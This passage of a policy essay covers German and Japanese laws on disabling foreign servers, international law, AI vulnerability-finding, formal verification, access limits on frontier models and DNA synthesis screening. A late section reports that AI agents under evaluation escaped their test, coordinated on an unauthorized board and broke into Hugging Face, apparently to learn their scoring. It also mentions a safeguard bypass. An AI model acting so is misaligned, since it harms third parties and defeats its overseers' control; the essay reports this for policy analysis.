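- The service may not take measures intended to endanger anyone's life or physical safety.
- It must operate outside Germany wherever that would be equally effective.

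The last condition reverses the usual order, in which a restrained actor would normally try a domestic substitute first and go abroad only if that failed. The German rule protects people in Germany from their own foreign intelligence service, which is a sensible goal, but it does so by making action abroad the default.

The BfV gets new domestic powers to redirect or block data during a cyberattack, and to delete or falsify data stored for use in one, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). These powers partly substitute for reach abroad, since the BfV could stop an attack inside Germany without touching the foreign server behind it.

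Warken made the government's main argument, that Germany was "simply too dependent" on other countries' intelligence services and that their help was too often a "one-way street", Newsday reported. American and other foreign services had supplied the decisive tips about several planned terrorist attacks in Germany. Warken told the Bundestag that the BND could not justify standing by when it was the only agency able to stop a serious threat, according to *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026).

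Germany does depend on Washington, but mostly for information about what attackers are planning. A power to disable servers doesn't replace that information. Better surveillance might, and the reform provides for that separately.

The Bundestag passed the reform on November 13 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. It was not yet in force in early December. The Bundesrat's last sitting before the court's deadline was on December 18, according to Freshfields' *Data on demand* (2026), and the government expected the new powers to begin in 2027.

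### What the German critics object to

GFF considers large parts of the reform unconstitutional. Its expert Kai Dittmann told DW (*Unconstitutional?*, 2026) that letting the BND conduct active cyber operations blurs the boundaries between the intelligence services, the police and the military. He also expects oversight to weaken just as the services become more powerful, because the federal data protection commissioner would lose most of her authority over them to the Independent Oversight Council.

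An earlier ruling by the court strengthens the first objection. It allowed intelligence services to start watching people on less evidence than the police need, partly because the services could not act on what they learned. If the BND and BfV can now delete data and disable machines, that reason for the lower threshold is weaker. The government could respond by requiring more evidence before any operation, which the rule about a named foreign power partly does for the BND.

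Sonja Eichwede, a Social Democrat, defended the powers in the Bundestag, saying that someone independent would review every intervention in a computer system in advance and that the BfV could step in only when the police could not. Clara Bünger of the Left Party countered that the BfV would gain powers that only the police had held, with no court to control it. GFF and other civil liberties groups may well get a ruling on this, since several said in August that they would go to the Constitutional Court.

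The internet industry association eco objects that when a service keeps software flaws secret so that it can break into servers, it also leaves German hospitals and companies exposed to anyone else who finds those flaws. Klaus Landefeld, an eco board member, said the state should get flaws fixed rather than use them for access.

Very little of the opposition in Germany concerned foreigners. The Greens abstained because they supported the BND's new powers and rejected the BfV's, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). Other opponents talked about informers, break-ins at private homes and a new Gestapo. *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* (Leisegang and Biselli, 2026) also stresses that the BND would be able to enter homes inside Germany and monitor journalists. In Japan, too, the secrecy of communications caused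 more controversy than the rights of countries whose servers Japan might enter.

### Disabling a server in an uninvolved country

Suppose an attacker is about to shut down a hospital in Osaka through a hijacked server in Brazil. Neither the server's owner nor the Brazilian government knows about the attack. Japanese officers could disable the server from Tokyo in a few minutes. Whether that would be lawful depends on three parts of international law.

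The first is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about when hacking violates it, as the dispute over American operations on allied servers showed. France considers any unauthorized penetration of its systems a violation. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no specific rule against such operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Germany took a middle position in 2021, saying that minor effects on another country's computers do not violate that country's sovereignty. Japan said the same year that an operation can violate sovereignty even if it is not an unlawful intervention, but did not say how serious the operation has to be.

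On the German view, deleting malicious software from a Brazilian router might need no excuse. Shutting down a server that also handled a Brazilian clinic's appointments would be harder to defend.

A case about sea mines suggests how a court might view operations against foreign servers. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy cleared the mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. But the court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing them, even though Britain had a real grievance and the mines were dangerous.

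If an operation does violate sovereignty, a state can try to justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that is allowed in order to make another state stop its own unlawful act. A countermeasure must be proportionate, reversible where possible, and aimed only at the responsible state. If Russia attacks Japan through servers in Brazil, Japan may take countermeasures against Russia, but that does not justify violating Brazil's sovereignty.

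The remaining justification is necessity, which does not require anyone to be at fault. A state may plead it only if the act is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped cause the danger can't plead necessity. Courts apply these conditions strictly. Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice found that the danger was too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

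| Situation | Japan's best legal argument |
|---|---|
| The host government is running the attack | Countermeasure against the host |
| The host knows of the attack and could stop it, but does nothing | Possibly a countermeasure, if the host has broken a duty to prevent such use of its territory |
| A different state is attacking through the host, which doesn't know | Necessity |
| A criminal gang is attacking through the host, which doesn't know | Necessity |

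The requirement that there be no other way is the hardest to meet. Japan could phone the hosting company, or use the 24-hour police contacts that members of the international convention on cybercrime maintain. The hospital could disconnect from the internet for an hour. Necessity might cover the Osaka case if nobody in Brazil answered and patients on ventilators were at risk. It would not have covered the GMO leak site, which came down without the state's help.

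Japan's law demands somewhat less than the plea of necessity under international law. Japanese police may act to prevent serious harm to property, whereas necessity protects only a state's essential interests. The foreign minister's advice therefore matters, because a large theft could satisfy Japanese law without justifying a plea of necessity. Germany's requirement to target the responsible state fits the law on countermeasures, but it doesn't help much if that state is using somebody else's server.

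No international court has yet ruled on the disabling of a foreign server.

### Were these states forced?

Officials in Japan and Germany had decided that guarding their own networks was not enough before AI became a reason to act. Japan announced its plan in the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and German politicians had been arguing about hacking back for years before that. AI has since made the case more urgent, and officials in both countries now cite it.

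Germany's recent history also suggests that it had a choice. In 2021 a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats rejected hacking back on principle in its coalition agreement. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Germany faced sabotage, plots against arms executives and, in August 2026, a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport. The danger grew, but disabling a server could have stopped few of these incidents.

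Germany's Constitutional Court required clearer limits and better oversight by the end of 2026, but it did not require the new powers. The government put the new powers into the same bill, which made it harder for parliament to reject them without missing the deadline.

Both countries could also have done more with the consent of the countries hosting the servers. In January 2021 police in Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine, the United States and several other countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Each force dealt with the servers on its own territory. Emotet's operators took about ten months to return, much longer than in most of the cases in the table above.

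In an operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hijacked hundreds of old routers, American officials had a court's permission to enter the routers remotely and delete the malicious software. The routers were in the United States. Some supporters of Japan's law cite this operation. It is a good argument for letting Japanese police clean up infected machines in Japan, which the new law also allows, but it does not show that they need to enter machines in other countries.

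Relying on the host country's consent fails when that country is hostile or can't act in time. Russia will not shut down a server for Germany if Russian intelligence is using it, and a request to a friendly country may sit unread over a weekend. If an attack on a hospital or a power grid is imminent, being able to act alone could save lives. Neither government has published evidence of how often such cases occur, or shown that domestic defenses would have failed in them.

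On the public evidence, Japan and Germany were under real pressure but chose broader powers than they needed to respond to it. Germany's power goes further because it extends to sabotaging a drone factory, which isn't necessary to stop a cyberattack. Japan's is narrower, and how its government uses the emergency exception will matter more than the wording of the law.

Under a more restrained version of this power, officials would ask the host country first, unless it was behind the attack or there was no time. They would remove only the malicious software and tell the host country afterwards what they had done. Japan and Germany would presumably want other countries to follow the same rules when acting against hijacked servers in Tokyo and Frankfurt.

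## Securing software at home with AI

Officials in Japan and Germany cite AI as a reason to act against foreign servers, because it helps attackers find weaknesses faster. AI also helps software owners find and fix the same weaknesses without acting abroad. If AI helps owners enough, the claim that home measures fall short would be wrong for much of cyber defense.

To break in through software, an attacker needs a flaw, a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner didn't intend. The attacker then writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw. The developer can correct the program with a patch, but it protects only the users who install it.

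### The race between exploits and patches

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). These libraries are free components that many other programs use. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 partners a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

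The same skill also helps attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These were the figures on November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
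|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. Some of the reports were recent, and 3,225 had not been through the outside review, so a few may have been false alarms. But many maintainers are volunteers, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Businesses that own their code can move faster, and in three weeks they used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A government could therefore get a good deal of protection by paying maintainers, without alarming other countries.

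Releasing a patch starts another race, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Suppose that every 14 days, half of the users still without the patch install it. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, 23 percent of users are still exposed when it is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, 95 percent are still exposed. The share would fall back to 23 percent only if half of the remaining users installed the patch every 11 hours.

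Some attackers exploit flaws before a patch is available. In a thread that Menon reposted, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch. Such an average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used secretly for months can pull it below zero.

Developers and researchers disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, according to a count by Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, reported in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If defenders could tell in advance which 1.4 percent would be exploited, they could fix the rest more slowly. But that share will probably rise as exploits become easier to develop, and the count leaves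 out attacks that nobody noticed.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Within six days in November 2026, Microsoft had an outage, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide, large American banks had disruptions, and a classified internal network at the National Security Agency failed. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, stresses that these incidents were not attacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress he had seen no indication that they were related.

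The Straits Times reports that American officials and security specialists think hurried patching was probably a major factor in the outages, though the causes of most remain unclear. Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to patching, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

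If each fix has a one in a thousand chance of breaking something important, an organization that installs 60 fixes in a month has a 6 percent chance of at least one breakdown. With 1,200 fixes, the chance is 70 percent. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and real fixes come in bundles that engineers test together, but the risk will rise with the number of fixes unless testing speeds up too.

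Even so, a failed patch usually does less harm than a successful attack. Engineers can often reverse a bad update, but nobody can take back secrets that a thief has copied. Organizations can also install patches on a few machines first, and rely more on protections that don't depend on any single patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed activity logs and logins that require more than a password. These measures are old, and a country that neglected them would have a weak case that it had to act abroad.

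### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification lets defenders rule out some flaws instead of racing attackers to find them. A tester can run a program on a million inputs and still miss the one that makes it fail. Formal verification replaces those trials with a mathematical proof that covers every input of a given kind.

Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. For example, it may say that the program must never write outside its own part of memory. Proving that the program meets the specification also requires a mathematical description of how the programming language or the chip behaves. A person or an AI model then writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if the AI makes things up, because the checker rejects any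 invalid proof and the AI can try again.

Before AI, such proofs took so much work that most developers could not consider them. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code. Verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no permitted input could crash the test program.

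The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

The guarantees have several limits:

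- They cover 239 test programs and the code those programs reach, which may not be everything in a library. Inputs must be smaller than 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains.
- They apply to a mathematical model of RISC-V chips, which are much less common in practice than the x86 chips in most servers.
- They leave out errors that arise when parts of a program run at the same time, and faults in the hardware.
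- A program can do the wrong thing without crashing.

The last limit matters most for security. One of the flaws Claude found in other work let an intruder bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and become an administrator. A proof that the program never crashes would not rule out this flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such mistakes rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

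The seL4 proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification requires, and in August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof, for the type of chip used in most phones, that the kernel keeps applications from learning information without authorization. The 20 person-years of work therefore produced a much stronger guarantee than Claude's proofs do, but for a much smaller program. Claude's proofs rule out one important class of flaw in a great deal of ordinary software, most of which nobody would have paid to verify by hand.

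Other researchers soon got past some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete program on an x86 chip. In November a Google DeepMind team verified the library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. One property they verified is that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026).

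Those proofs depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and chip description that people have to trust. An error there could lead to a valid proof of the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate verification, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. That would undercut the American doctrine of persistent engagement, which assumes that new software will always bring new weaknesses. The paper is too hopeful about the next few years, because hospitals and factories will keep running old software that nobody has verified. Proofs also don't help when an attacker logs in with a stolen password, as happened to the customers of the Japanese company GMO.

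In the longer run, verification is probably the strongest reason to think a restrained actor could protect its networks from within its own territory. A proof about a bank's software passes Jervis's test of a defensive weapon because nobody can use it to attack a neighbor, unlike models that search for flaws, which can search a neighbor's software just as well.

### What AI developers can see

American hunt-forward teams work abroad partly to find out who is planning an attack, which patches and proofs can't show. AI developers can learn some of this from their own offices. Requests to a hosted model and its answers pass through servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The developer can search this traffic for signs of hacking, link suspicious accounts to each other and close them.

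In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 organizations worldwide, a case SC Media also describes. By Anthropic's account, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though some of the passwords it reported stealing did not work. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified victims.

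The NSA had to enter Chinese hackers' computers to learn whom they planned to target next. Anthropic learned something similar because the hackers used its services, but only after the campaign had begun and they had already broken into a few of their targets. SC Media reports that in 2026 the company said it might start blocking suspicious traffic in real time, but conceded that this would hinder legitimate security research.

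This kind of monitoring is hard to classify as consented or unconsented reach, because users agree to the company's terms but their governments have not agreed to anything. A hospital in Lyon that checks its software with an American model may be revealing the software's weak points to an American company. A state with no leading AI developer also depends on the foreign company to pass on what it sees.

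Attackers can hide their use of a model from its developer by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and running it on their own computers. In November 2025 Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that got its commands from Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, so Hugging Face had a direct view of the requests but Qwen's developer did not. If the hackers had run Qwen on their own machines, no AI company would have seen the requests.

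A capable intelligence service can avoid AI developers' monitoring by using models they don't host. The best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 can, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, though they are unlikely to match the stronger Mythos 5 soon. Developers can therefore best observe attackers who are careless or need the strongest hosted models. Their reports are a useful domestic substitute for some threat intelligence, but a poor one against the most patient states.

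### Who gets the best defensive models

Most countries do not have a company that makes the strongest models, so defending software at home can still mean relying on a foreign supplier. In 2026 European officials learned that this supply could stop quickly.

American and British organizations got Mythos Preview first. European finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, The Next Web reports. On June 1 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The next day the company confirmed it was adding 150 organizations in about 15 countries, according to CPO Magazine.

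Within two weeks the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the less powerful version Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government acted because researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. But Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, the German Marshall Fund reports.

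The order also hurt American defenders. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview, while ENISA was left without access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). More than 100 American and allied security specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

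In late June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1 with stronger safeguards. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not test Mythos 5 until September, more than three months after Anthropic agreed to give it access. By then ENISA had access to OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

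European computers still had some protection in the meantime. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, users in Athens get the same patch as users in Chicago. As with disease warning, everyone benefits when somebody finds the problem. But Europe lacked the strongest tool for checking software that only Europeans use or maintain, such as a tax office's own programs. This gap matters because no American company has much reason to check a Portuguese tax system.

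A restrained actor can reduce this dependence by using several suppliers and by keeping its own copy of a model with downloadable weights. Nobody can revoke that copy, and its owner can use it to examine secret software without sending the software abroad. It will be weaker than the best hosted models, but many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws. Because downloadable models run outside their developers' control, attackers can use them unseen, but defenders can also depend on them. A government that banned them to stop attackers would have to give up that benefit for defenders.

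The German Marshall Fund thinks full technological independence is neither achievable nor practical for Europe. It expects European governments to use homegrown systems for national security data and American ones for most business. Even homegrown systems for national security data may be too ambitious for a small country, and a contract that guarantees access in an emergency would be more useful than a weak national model. But such a contract gives little protection if the company's own government orders it to cut off access.

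### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on an unauthorized message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the AI evaluation organization METR. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. No government ordered the attack, and OpenAI did not intend it.

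If the agents had instead broken into a hospital in Munich, German police could have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers, but disabling those computers would have been a poor response. The quickest remedy would have been to call OpenAI, which could stop its own agents. A counterattack might also have destroyed records that investigators needed, and Germany could not have pleaded necessity because there was another way to stop the harm.

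Better defenses on the victim's side would have helped, as they would against any intruder, but it is more useful to ask how to keep such agents inside the test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee this, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Someone also has to find out why the agents behaved as they did, and an outsider can't learn that from the victim's network.

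The METR team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, a short time to study an attack in which the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The team wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But a company that controls access can steer an investigation away from awkward questions without redacting anything. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

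American authorities can compel more. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A foreign government that fears becoming the next victim has no such authority over a laboratory in San Francisco. It could ask the United States to let its experts join inspections, which would be reach by consent. It could also make safety reports a condition of selling AI services in its own market, a home measure that puts pressure on a foreign company. Neither would help with a developer that doesn't sell in that market and whose government keeps its tests secret.

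## Proposals to prevent attacks everywhere

If one person anywhere could make a weapon that kills millions, a country would be safe only if somebody were stopping such people in every other country too. This is the strongest argument for acting beyond a country's own borders, because it sets no obvious limit on where action would be needed. A barrier in Panama or an agreement with Zambia covers one place, but this danger could come from any town with a laboratory.

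### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck.

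Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough. No government could have removed those materials from the world, and among billions of people, some would have used them to build bombs.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least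 as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Homemade nuclear bombs |
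| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | Many people each do a little damage because it benefits them | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 creates the most pressure to watch people everywhere. Bostrom describes a pathogen that five semiskilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. He writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance of its citizens or some other nearly perfect safeguard. He compares a state that refused because it valued privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. By that reasoning, Germany might count as such a state because its Constitutional Court protects even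 foreigners from surveillance by German intelligence.

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them too weak. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favors slowing the most dangerous lines of research. Dissuading half of the people who would cause mass destruction might cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows whether a future weapon would need thousands of such people or just one.

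The remaining option is preventive policing, which means catching people while they prepare an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it finds. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Some states would refuse to take part, so the scheme also needs global governance strong enough to compel them. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose the scheme in an emergency would be enough.

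### Abuse, error and lock-in

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that it might create more of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in a Liu Cixin novel who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence that this would happen, but the effect could cancel the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance stopped nine attacks in ten but made ten times as many people want to attack, as many attacks would succeed as before.

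In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would decide what "humanity" needs protection from. They fear that a global security elite would pursue the interests of the strongest states and present them as humanity's. Metternich's claim that Austria had a duty to supervise the Italian states is an early example of that danger.

Even a very accurate system would make many errors. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would accept jailing innocent people at about that rate after the loss of a few cities.

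Lock-in is the hardest of these harms to undo. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and there would be no other country to flee to or learn from. Supporters of a long reflection want to avoid this kind of permanence.

Bostrom replies that the system could require several independent bodies to approve its use and show each of them only the information it needs. Governments could also build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might leave them only days to react. He concedes that building it in advance would make oppression more likely, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He says he hasn't weighed all the arguments, and claims only that the hypothesis adds a reason in favor of surveillance and global governance.

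The point about panic is a good reason to write legal limits early, but a weaker reason to build the system, because a government that panicked later would already have the system.

Robin Hanson, the critic of the long reflection, questions whether the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post, he said nobody had shown him data in which small groups become more destructive over time. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked and found no strong trend. Hanson also warned that rules designed for extreme cases tend to be bad. Bostrom is worried about a single future discovery, which the lack of a past trend doesn't rule out, and AI has improved enormously since 2018. But the best public trial of AI help for novices in the laboratory was inconclusive, so the case for watching everyone still depends on a forecast.

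### The arithmetic of partial coverage

Suppose that N people or groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 10,000 such actors and a probability of one in a million each, that is about 1 percent a year, or almost 40 percent over 50 years.

If governments could reliably stop 90 percent of these actors, 1,000 would remain, and the yearly chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. Over 50 years it would be about 5 percent. Partial coverage is therefore worth a great deal when few people are capable of an attack, but it helps much less when many are:

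| Capable actors | Yearly chance with no coverage | With 90% covered | With 99% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Bostrom and his critics mainly disagree about which row applies. In the bottom row, only nearly perfect coverage of the whole world would help, which leads him to the idea of people wearing cameras around their necks. In the top row, ordinary policing in most countries would provide most of the protection needed. AI could move the world down the table by giving more people the skill to carry out an attack, and controls on materials could move it back up.

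These figures assume that attackers stay where they are. If half of the attackers in covered places moved to places without coverage, the yearly chance in the 10,000-actor example would be 0.55 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If nine in ten moved, it would be 0.91 percent, eliminating most of the benefit.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains why the amount of movement matters so much. He sorts global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it pays, by how countries' efforts combine. Some need only one successful effort, such as a laboratory publishing a virus's genetic sequence. Others, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depend on the total effort. Weakest-link goods depend on whoever does least. Smallpox threatened every country until Somalia, the last country where it was spreading, stopped it in 1977.

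The effect of preventing attacks in one country depends on whether attackers can move to another. If they can't, each country that polices its own territory lowers the overall risk by its share, so the risk depends on the countries' combined effort. If attackers can move freely, everyone's risk depends on the least careful country. Attackers can change suppliers online in a few minutes, but moving a laboratory across a border is difficult and may attract attention.

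There is also some hope of agreement on weakest-link goods. Once nearly every other country has done its part, the last one gains a lot by joining, and if it can't afford to, the others have good reason to pay. Smallpox was eradicated without anyone conquering Somalia, the last country where it spread naturally. But paying a government to join doesn't help if it wants the weapon itself.

### Screening DNA orders

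A biologist who needs a gene usually orders it from a company, which builds the DNA and mails it. The company's software screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether the purpose is legitimate. Screening affects only people who buy DNA, so it is far less intrusive than watching everyone. Bostrom himself suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

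Companies started nucleic acid screening on their own. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private developers had written screening software, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long said that its members, who agree to screen orders, have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. But only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Many of the rest are in poorer countries whose governments have not yet considered screening. The number of companies matters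 more than their size, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, want more than 80 percent of companies to be screening orders by 2030, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep it unclear which companies might let an order through. If 80 percent of companies screened and 90 percent of those caught a particular order, a buyer who chose a company at random would be stopped 72 percent of the time, but a buyer who knew which companies didn't screen would never be stopped. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to find the companies with the weakest screening, but also harder for the public to check that companies do what they promise.

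Tests have exposed failures by companies as well as by software. In one, a group led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A newer problem is that AI can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer resembles known threats. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested short fragments of such sequences on four screening programs that developers had recently updated to deal with AI. Two detected them reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. These results are encouraging for the best software, but they don't solve the problem of companies that run old software or none.

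American rules on buying synthetic DNA have changed twice in three years. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. The first requirements were due to take effect in April 2025 and stricter ones in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

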